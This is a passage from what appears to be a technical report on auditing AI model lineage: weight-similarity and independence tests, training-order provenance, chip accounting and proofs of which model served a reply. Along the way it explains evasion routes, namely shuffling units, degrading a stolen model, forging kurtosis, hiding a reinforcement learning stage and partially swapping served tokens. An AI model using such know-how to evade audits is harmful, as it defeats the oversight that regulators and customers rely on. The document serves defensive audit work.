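Upstage responded the next day with a live-streamed session. Digital Today reports that chief executive Kim Sung-hoon presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, with about 2,000 watching online. According to KoreaTechDesk, he showed the training loss starting high and falling gradually as benchmark scores rose. By 3 January Ko had apologised, explaining that he had gone public before cross-checking his claim. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* quotes him accepting that similar layer values alone could hardly establish that the models shared weights.

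Kim's rebuttal also contained an error. He said that the LayerNorm weights made up only about 0.0004% of Solar Open, which agrees with the architecture in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). With the usual two LayerNorm vectors of 4,096 weights in each of the 48 layers, plus one at the end, the model has 397,312 LayerNorm weights out of 102.6 billion in total. But Digital Today reports that he took this to mean the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The figure is only the size of the part Ko had compared, and doesn't show whether the rest matched.

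Kim also pointed out that Solar Open's vocabulary of about 196,000 tokens shared only 80,000, or 41%, with the other model's. This is weak evidence, since a developer can replace a model's vocabulary and keep most of its other weights. Upstage made a better argument when it reanalyzed the models' LayerNorm patterns with another measure, the Pearson correlation, and found no match, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

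### The evidence at the live session

The loss curves are consistent with training from random weights. With Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, a model trained that way should start at a loss of about ln 196,608, or 12.2, while a fine-tuned copy would normally start much lower. However, Upstage drew the curves from its own logs, and none of the press accounts describes anyone computing digests of the checkpoints, regenerating the initial weights from a seed or replaying a segment of training.

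Upstage had tracked its experiments with Weights & Biases. The vendor's customer story, *How Upstage proved the origin of their leading AI model*, says that every training run was verifiable and time-stamped. If the vendor stored the records on its own servers, they would have been hard for Upstage to backdate, and so better evidence than files on Upstage's machines. But a time-stamped loss value doesn't identify the weights that produced it, and the story doesn't mention digests of the weights.

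Upstage needed much less evidence to answer Ko than to show that it had trained from scratch. Ko's claim concerned two models whose weights outsiders could compare. Such comparisons cannot establish training from scratch, however many are made, because the weights could have come from an unpublished model. Establishing it requires a verified root and a record of the training that followed.

According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry said it judged originality by evidence such as random initial weights and complete traceability of training, and that Upstage's model would undergo further verification before the programme's first evaluation. If Upstage had committed to its seed and initialisation code, an auditor could have recomputed the initial weights and replayed the first segment of training.

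GLM-4.5-Air did influence Solar Open in another way. According to Upstage's technical report, dated two days after the apology, the company used answers from several models, including GLM-4.5-Air, to train a classifier that rates how difficult a question is. It then used the classifier to select data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Upstage also kept Solar Open's arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both facts are compatible with Solar Open having started from random weights.

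The dispute over Naver Cloud, another of the five teams, concerned its use of a component from Alibaba's Qwen models. A borrowed component adds a parent to the lineage graph, but the rest of the model can still start from random weights. Whether such a model counts as independent depends on the programme's rules. According to KoreaTechDesk, a model that reuses any pretrained weights no longer qualifies as "from scratch" under the programme's criteria.

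### Why unrelated weights can be 97% similar

Ko used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, x and y:

cos = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

Suppose the lists are independent, but both have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average product of two entries is then μ², and the average square of an entry is μ² + σ². For long lists this gives

cos ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²)

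If σ is 18% of μ, the result is 1/1.0324, or about 0.97. With 4,096 entries, chance would rarely change it by more than 0.002. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so two unrelated models can easily reach Ko's figure.

Two unrelated lists can have a high cosine similarity when their means are not zero. For example, the cosine of x = (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2) and y = (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2) is 4.00/4.16, or 0.96, although knowing whether an entry of x is high or low doesn't help predict the corresponding entry of y. The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's mean first and is exactly 0 here.

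A cosine of 0.968 is slight evidence against Ko's claim. Fine-tuning would have to change the LayerNorm weights by at least 25% of their overall size to produce that cosine from identical weights. The fine-tuning measured in *Sparse but Critical* changed the models' weights by less than 1% of their overall size, which corresponds to a cosine above 0.9999. Much longer training could move the weights further, so this doesn't rule out copying.

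Pearson correlation subtracts the mean, but it will still be high for unrelated models if an analyst puts the LayerNorm weights of all layers in one list and the weights grow with depth in both models. Similar distributions are also weak evidence of shared ancestry. Ko wrote in a later post that the two models' token embeddings had almost the same distribution, but he attributed this to similar architecture and training code. An analyst needs a baseline that preserves these similarities and removes only the effect of shared ancestry.

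### Independence tests

Shuffling one model's hidden units provides such a baseline. A hidden unit is one of the intermediate values that a layer computes, and the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping units 17 and 3,000, along with all the weights into and out of them, leaves the model's output unchanged. Random initialisation makes every order equally likely, and ordinary training treats all units alike. Unit 17 of one model should therefore resemble unit 17 of another no more than it resembles any other unit there, unless both models descend from the same initial weights.

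*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this symmetry into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. The simplest version measures how similar the models are, shuffles one model's units many times, and counts how often a shuffled copy is at least as similar to the other model as the original was. The resulting p-value is the probability of at least that much similarity if the models are independent. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01.

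Ko could have computed a baseline of this kind for his figure. The 4,096 positions in a LayerNorm vector are also interchangeable, as long as the analyst shuffles them in the same way throughout the model. If the shuffled copies also had cosines of about 0.97, his result would not have been evidence of copying.

To get much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues match each unit in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other, using each counterpart only once. They then measure how well the matches preserve the original order with the Spearman rank correlation,

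r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and that of its match. If five units match positions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, then Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders do at least this well, so the p-value is about 0.04. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the p-values from all layers.

The main experiment covered 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the matching tests found all of them. For the related pairs the paper lists that involve Llama 2, the p-value was too small for a 64-bit number to represent. One of these relatives, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2, yet its answers were less similar to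 Llama 2's than were those of the first Llama model, which is unrelated to Llama 2.

A test can lead to a false accusation if it mistakes similar but independently trained models for relatives. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, data and method but different initial weights and data order. They ran four tests at each of four checkpoints, and the p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, about what chance would produce. This was only one pair, trained on at most 18 billion tokens, but there is also a mathematical proof that three of the four tests have a low rate of false alarms. The proof requires only that one of the two models was trained in a way that treats units alike, so a developer can test a rival's model without trusting the rival.

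A thief can defeat these exact tests by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. A second version resists this by matching the units twice, using two weight matrices that a shuffle must reorder in the same way, and checking whether the two sets of matches agree. It has no proven error rate, but its scores on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as valid p-values should be. It still detected the relationship after researchers replaced one layer's feed-forward block with a wider one trained from scratch, a test they repeated for each of the model's 32 layers.

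This version also works on individual components and on models of different sizes. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to create Llama 3.2 3B. A separate comparison of individual weight matrices found signs that the hybrid model StripedHyena shared its embeddings and some attention weights with Mistral 7B. These localised tests suit disputes about a borrowed component. They would also suit comparing Solar Open with GLM-4.5-Air, because the exact tests need layers of equal size and Upstage says its expert layers differ in size from GLM-4.5's.

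The tests can't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings, since both pairs share initial weights. They also classify a model as independent if it learned only from another model's answers, a process called distillation.

### Traces of the training order

An auditor who can query a model but not download it can use the order of the training data as another test of ancestry. Language models tend to remember recent examples better than older ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare this memory to a palimpsest, a reused parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing.

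Suppose Alice suspects that Bob fine-tuned her model. She takes a sample of her training examples and measures the probability Bob's model assigns to each one. She calculates the Spearman correlation between those probabilities and the order in which her own model saw the examples. If she shuffled her data and Bob's model is independent of her run, any correlation is due to chance, whatever data Bob used, so the test has an exact p-value. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so she can reduce the noise by subtracting an unrelated model's scores for the same examples.

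The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1 in the initial tests on unmodified models, so Alice needs many examples. At a correlation of 0.01, she needs about 315,000 examples to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸. In the experiments, subtracting the scores of an unrelated model cut the number of queries about tenfold.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. All but six had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. Three of the Pythia fine-tunes had p-values above 10⁻⁵, but they had become much worse at predicting the pretraining text. A thief might therefore escape detection by damaging the stolen model. Long training weakened the traces of data order but didn't remove them, and an OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

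The experiments also exposed an apparent error in the public lineage record of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. According to its documentation, the model was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its memorization followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Finding the discrepancy did not require suspecting anyone of dishonesty.

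Even if Bob provides only text, Alice can count how often it repeats phrases from each part of her data. In the experiments, this required several hundred thousand tokens of text. For a more sensitive test, she can repeat the last part of her training with the data in other orders, then check whether her original model assigns Bob's text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. Kuditipudi and colleagues simulated this with AI2's three versions of OLMo 2, which differ in the order of their last 50 billion training tokens. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was about 0.006 for the 1-billion-weight model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-weight model, though results varied widely.

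That experiment separated siblings whose histories differed only in roughly the last 1% of pretraining, which the hidden-unit test can't do. The same idea might show whether B1, in the earlier example of a mistaken registry entry, started from P99 or P100. If it started from P99, its weights should show no trace of the data order in the final 2,000 steps. Nobody has shown that this works for a model with 405 billion weights.

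The test needs the training data in the order it was used, which developers may not want to share. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. In a dispute like Upstage's, Zhipu would have to provide the data. Upstage could instead have shown that Solar Open showed traces of the order of Upstage's own data, but a copy of GLM-4.5-Air would also show them after enough further training at Upstage.

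### Recovering a family tree and its direction

Neither test shows which of two related models came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* proposes a way to use only the weights to recover both the links in a family tree and their direction.

To find the links, the method measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance rose almost perfectly with the number of edges between them. To find the direction, it uses the kurtosis of the weights, which measures how many extreme values they contain:

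k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

The kurtosis of each layer's weights, measured about the layer's mean, tended to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning. An algorithm then finds the tree that minimizes total distance plus a penalty for edges whose direction conflicts with this trend.

Suppose the distances are 1.0 between X and Y, 1.1 between Y and Z, and 1.5 between X and Z. The two shortest links form the chain X–Y–Z. Suppose also that the kurtosis is 5.2 for X, 5.0 for Y and 4.9 for Z. If the links represent fine-tuning, X is the root, but if they represent further pretraining, Z is the root. The method can't determine which kind of training took place, so the analyst has to supply that information, which in a dispute may come from the developer under suspicion.

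The main tests used four collections of 105 image models, each containing five family trees. The method placed and directed between 83% and 100% of the edges correctly. It scored lowest where some models were fully fine-tuned and others had only adapters. Accuracy was 79% for a deeper tree of 121 models. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method got one edge wrong, making version 1.4 a child of 1.3 when they were siblings. These results may not carry over to large language models that have gone through several kinds of training. The method also gives each model a single parent, so it can't represent M.

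A dishonest developer could probably reverse the inferred direction of descent. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, setting 100 values to 20 standard deviations from the mean would raise the kurtosis by almost 1. If the developer chose weights with little effect on the output, users might not notice. Anchored digests are much better evidence of which model came first.

### Fingerprints published in 2026

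Much of the newer work reduces each model to a compact fingerprint and compares the fingerprints. Several methods use singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values, so they still match if someone reorders a copied matrix to disguise it. *SELF* (2025) combines singular values with eigenvalues, a related property, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses similar spectral fingerprints to trace lineage. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) computes its fingerprint from the stored weights, without running the model.

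A fingerprint can repeat Ko's mistake if it measures features that all models of one design share. *SELF* notes that earlier methods based on internal parameters often had high false-positive rates. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) requires unrelated models to score low even when they have the same architecture. *Stemma* (2026), which identifies relatives from their answers to 40 multiple-choice questions, tests for this problem. Three of its seven model families build on Qwen and have similar architectures and training recipes but different origins.

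*Stemma* also counts distilled models as descendants, while Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues count them as independent. Both definitions are reasonable, but a lineage graph of weights has no edge for distillation, so an auditor who finds a match using *Stemma* can't conclude that the two models share weights.

Before making an accusation, an auditor also needs to know how often the method is wrong. *Stemma* reports how well its scores rank related pairs above unrelated ones, but not the chance that a particular match is false. If an auditor compared a model with 10,000 unrelated public models using exact p-values, a threshold of 0.01 would produce about 100 false matches, while a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would almost certainly produce none. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) attempts to bring statistical guarantees of this kind to the wider search for a model's origins.

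### Checking a declared graph against the weights

In the running example, the auditor can use these tests to look for contradictions in the developer's record before paying for any replay.

| Suspicion | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A6 does not descend from P100 | Independence test on P100 and A6 | An ordinary p-value, such as 0.4 |
| M contains weights from another company's model | Independence test on M and that model, component by component | A very small p-value for some components |
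| The developer pretrained on other data | Training-order test on P100 with the committed data | No trace of the declared order |
| Reinforcement learning took place between P100 and A1 | None of these tests | |

An unremarkable p-value for P100 and A6 would be hard to reconcile with an honest claim that the two are related, because every related pair in the Llama experiments had a tiny one. The auditor should still repeat the comparison with the version of the test that is robust to shuffled units, in case a program had reordered them. Finding no trace of the data order is weaker evidence against the claim, because the training-order test also gave unconvincing results for some genuine descendants.

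A match with another company's model would contradict the claim that the graph has a single random root. It would not show whether the developer copied the other company's weights, the other company copied the developer's, or both started from the same public model. If the match suggested a merge, the auditor could add the other model to the least-squares fit and check whether the residual shrank.

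The hidden reinforcement learning does not change any of these results. A1 descends from P100 whether or not the developer inserted the 400 steps, so the independence test would give a tiny p-value either way. A training-order test could in principle detect the extra stage, but the auditor would need the reinforcement learning data in the order it was used, which only the developer that hid the stage has.

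## What a complete-looking lineage cannot prove

If the auditor replayed all 112 training edges in the example, recomputed the merge and the quantisation, and got a match within a tight tolerance every time, that would rule out a hidden stage among R's ancestors. This would take roughly as much compute as training the model again. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the developer had trained other models, or whether one of them had generated R's training data.

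### Runs that nobody recorded

Checking digests cannot reveal a training run that the developer never logged, because that run has no digest to check. Shavit (2023) acknowledges in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that if companies published hashed transcripts of their large training runs, this would not prove that they hadn't also trained undisclosed models.

Shavit's remedy is to account for the hardware. An auditor who knows of every chip that could train a large model, and what each one did, can rule out an unrecorded run. The scheme has five parts:

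1. A registry names the owner of every specialised AI chip from the factory onwards. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips, so governments could monitor production at the source.
2. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory and stores a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it.
3. For each hash, the developer supplies a hashed transcript of the run it came from, covering the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.
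4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and unreported hashes.
5. The inspectors test the transcripts by replaying segments.

The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load other weights just before each snapshot.

Here the auditor starts from weights found on a chip and looks for their place in the record, whereas an ordinary replay starts from an entry in the record. A snapshot taken during the 400 hidden steps of reinforcement learning would not match any point in the record, because no declared segment passes through those weights. Shavit lists the fraction of steps trained by reinforcement learning among the things a verifier could determine.

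The scheme works best for very large runs. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and that the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a run. If a developer owns 100,000 chips, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations takes 771 chip inspections a year, while catching one the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, takes about 24,300. Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

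The hidden stage in the example is far smaller than GPT-3's training. If each of its 400 steps uses 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens, the model writes and then trains on 4 billion tokens. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per weight and training on it about 6, so the total is

8 × 405 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²²

At the speed Shavit assumes for an H100, the stage would take one chip 150 days, or 1,000 chips a few hours. It would leave about 15 snapshots, compared with about 42,000 from pretraining. If the developer reported none of the 15, inspectors who examined a fraction q of its 100,000 chips would find at least one with probability 1 − e^(−15q). For a 90% chance, they would need to examine about 15,000 chips. Shavit acknowledges that the framework doesn't cover small-scale training, and that fine-tuning an existing large model can also cause harm.

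Shavit also lists several unsolved problems. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and firmware can't easily distinguish that from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The replay in the last part has to withstand a developer that knows the true transcript and may use more compute to forge a false one than the original run used. Shavit knows of no method that provably withstands this. Making developers commit to their data before training would help, but it isn't clear how to do this for reinforcement learning.

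Later proposals rely less on data from the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes sensors that measure power use and other physical signals from outside. These should be harder for a hostile data-centre operator to manipulate, and they reveal less about the model, but their measurements are coarse. If the developer runs 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, the hidden stage uses less than 0.02% of the accelerator time, and a power reading accurate to 1% would miss it.

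Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined another approach at the workshop, in which a chip must prove what its memory holds or that the memory has been erased. If a chip can promptly answer questions about declared data that fills its whole memory, it has no room there for an undeclared model. Such methods might avoid the need to replace or retrofit hardware. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches a reference architecture for such checks and lists the privacy of AI users among its most important properties.

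Accounting for chips could eventually support a claim that a company has stopped large training runs, but it is a poor way to find 400 steps of reinforcement learning. Replaying the fine-tuning edges takes less work and is much more sensitive to training on that scale.

### Learning from another model's answers

A model can also learn a great deal from another model's outputs without inheriting any of its weights. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* relays a 2026 report by The Information that xAI spent months training coding models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic revoked official access in January, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service. The account comes from a single outlet, but Musk had already admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train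 Grok, and called this industry standard.

If xAI had kept a perfect lineage of weights, Claude would not appear in it. Each coding model would descend from an earlier xAI checkpoint, and a replay on the committed data would reproduce the model. The digest of the data would also match, because it covers only the text, not who wrote it.

To show this kind of influence, the developer needs a separate record of its data. For each batch of generated text, the record should name the model that wrote it (by digest if possible, otherwise by product name and date) and include the prompts and the rules for choosing which answers to keep. The other model's provider may have request logs that confirm the record, though requests made through personal accounts or an intermediary would be harder to attribute. If the record is missing, tests such as Stemma, which treats distilled models as descendants,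 may provide a lead.

The same gap affects the declaration about R. Suppose the developer trained a separate model, T, with reinforcement learning, had it write 50,000 answers, and used them for the supervised fine-tuning in branch A. No reinforcement learning changed the weights of R or its ancestors, so the declaration is literally true and every replay succeeds. Yet R may have picked up habits that T's reward encouraged. If the regulator requires extra tests because of those habits, it should also ask about models that wrote the training data.

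The lineage graph could show this with data edges from T to the dataset and from the dataset to A1. The auditor could then search for reinforcement learning along both kinds of edge, but someone has to decide how far the search goes. Text from the public web now includes answers from chatbots trained with reinforcement learning, so a rule that counted every trace would flag nearly every new model. A rule limited to model-generated text that the developer deliberately produced or bought would be easier to apply, but it would still leave borderline cases, such as Upstage's indirect use of GLM-4.5-Air's answers to select training data.

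### What a stage taught the model

The code digest in A1's record shows which training program and settings the developer committed to, but not what the model learned. The name of a stage is not a reliable guide either. Reinforcement learning on school maths, with one short answer per question, might do little to make a model pursue goals. Supervised fine-tuning might do much more if the examples are transcripts in which an AI system plans a task, runs commands and tries again after each failure. The auditor therefore has to read the reward program and a sample of the training data, then test the checkpoints from before and after the stage on the same tasks. A lineage record helps by identifying which checkpoints to compare. The results will still be noisy, since P100 is a base model and may fail a task only because it doesn't follow instructions well.

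A model with no recorded reinforcement-learning stage can still be part of an agent. An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps and acts on its surroundings, for example by editing files or sending messages. A simple agent program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. It runs each tool the model requests, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model reports that it has finished. R could answer single questions in a chat window and also run inside such a program, with the same digest in both.

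The declaration is still somewhat informative, because a model trained to complete long tasks will probably be a better agent than one that wasn't. But to find out what R can do as an agent, an auditor needs to test it with tools. The developer should also record the deployed system, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that users don't normally see), the tools, their permissions and the version of the agent program. If customers build their own agents around R, the developer may not know what tools they use, so the auditor should also test R with the auditor's own capable agent program.

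### Whether the recorded model answers the customers

A customer who uses a model over the internet receives only text. The provider could be running a cheaper model, lower-precision weights or a different system prompt, and R's digest would still be valid. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Anthropic worked with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare to develop FlashProve, a prototype for checking which model produced a reply, and published it in November 2026.

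The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After answering a request, it generates a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produces that reply from the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, reply and proof can check this on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights. The proof covers an integer-only version of the model, because floating-point results can vary and a proof needs one definite result to check.

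Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with about 400 billion weights, using a version that a third party had compressed to 4 bits. Help Net Security reports these results for one H100:

- The prover handles about 110 tokens per second.
- A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.
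- Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the proofs required 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for running models, needed to process the same text. If an auditor requested proofs for only one in 1,000 replies, chosen after the provider had sent them, the proofs would add an average of 7% to 10% to the GPU time needed to process the text.

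FlashProve is still far from ready for such an audit. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve is labeled an unmaintained research artifact in its repository, and that Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into its commercial Claude services. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens and only mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't cover R if R is a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. The team proved the protocol's security properties in the proof assistant Lean, but the proofs don't cover the fast C++ code.

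The mismatch between integers and floating-point numbers is a bigger problem. Ticong reports that the researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, cites Anthropic's finding that the two versions' top choices differ at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. At the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match at every token less than 0.1% of the time if the differences were independent. A failed match is therefore no evidence that a provider swapped models, unless the provider promised to serve the integer version. FlashProve also offers a looser check, which gives weaker assurance.

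Two other systems make different compromises. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes one that checks the floating-point computation itself.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation covered | Integer version of the model | Integer version of the model | The floating-point model as served, within tolerances |
| Part of the reply checked | One token by default, or all of them | The whole reply, including random sampling | A random sample of the computation and tokens |
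| Model tested | About 400 billion weights | About 32 billion | 0.6 billion in the main proof |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | By design, but part of the security proof is unfinished |

Solberg's system handles contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, but it takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer version of the model, whose top choice matches the original model's at only 86.3% of positions. Song's commitment covers hidden prompts and the sampling rule as well as the weights, so it would also help establish how a provider had set up an agent. But under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these limits to catch providers that replace the whole model with a cheaper one, and stricter limits cost more.

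None of these proofs is automatically linked to the lineage record. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so an auditor can't compare it with R's SHA-256 digest. The record would need one more edge, from R to the integer version, and someone with access to both would have to confirm that the commitment covers the integer version. Otherwise, the customer knows that the same committed model answered each time, but not that it is the model whose history the auditor checked.

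### What the developer can keep secret

Almost all the evidence above requires the developer to show someone information it would rather keep private. An architecture may have taken years of experiments to develop. Failed experiments are valuable too, since a competitor who learned that a change of optimiser didn't cure Marin's loss spikes could avoid paying for the same experiment. An auditor's copy of the weights could also leak or be stolen.

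An auditor needs evidence about the architecture and about abandoned experiments, because nobody can replay a segment without the architecture, and an undeclared run might look just like an abandoned experiment. Whether the developer can provide this evidence and still keep its secrets depends on whether a person has to see them or only a machine that both sides trust.

Shavit proposes using a "trusted cluster" for this purpose, disconnected from outside networks. The developer first hands over only hashes of its transcripts. Later it loads the real data, settings and checkpoints into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, replays the chosen segments and reports whether they pass, so the inspectors never see the raw files. The cluster would have to be large, because the full training state of the example model takes 5.67 TB, which would fill the memory of 71 H100s before any training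 began. Shavit expects that suitable clusters could be difficult to maintain. Processors with built-in confidential computing could protect data without a neutral building, but *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current versions as generally unsuitable for models that need several terabytes of memory.

The auditor doesn't need most of the results from failed experiments. It needs to know that each run existed, which checkpoint it started from, which processors it used and for how long, and the digest of its settings. The developer can keep the loss curves and benchmark scores sealed. If a run lasted long enough to include the hidden stage, the trusted cluster can open its settings and report only whether they include reinforcement learning. A competitor who obtained this log would learn how many attempts the developer made, but little about why they failed. That disclosure seems reasonable in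 exchange for a declaration that could spare the developer expensive tests.

The public needs less information than the auditor, but even a proof meant for the public can reveal secrets. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Solberg calculates that Sable would expose a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. Song points out that even a provider's failure to produce a proof can leak information, because the failure may depend on the model's hidden calculations.

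Shavit suggests that auditors, too, keep some of their tests private, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a developer has to commit to its transcript without knowing how they will examine it. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed audits in which the developer doesn't share its model and the auditor doesn't share its tests.
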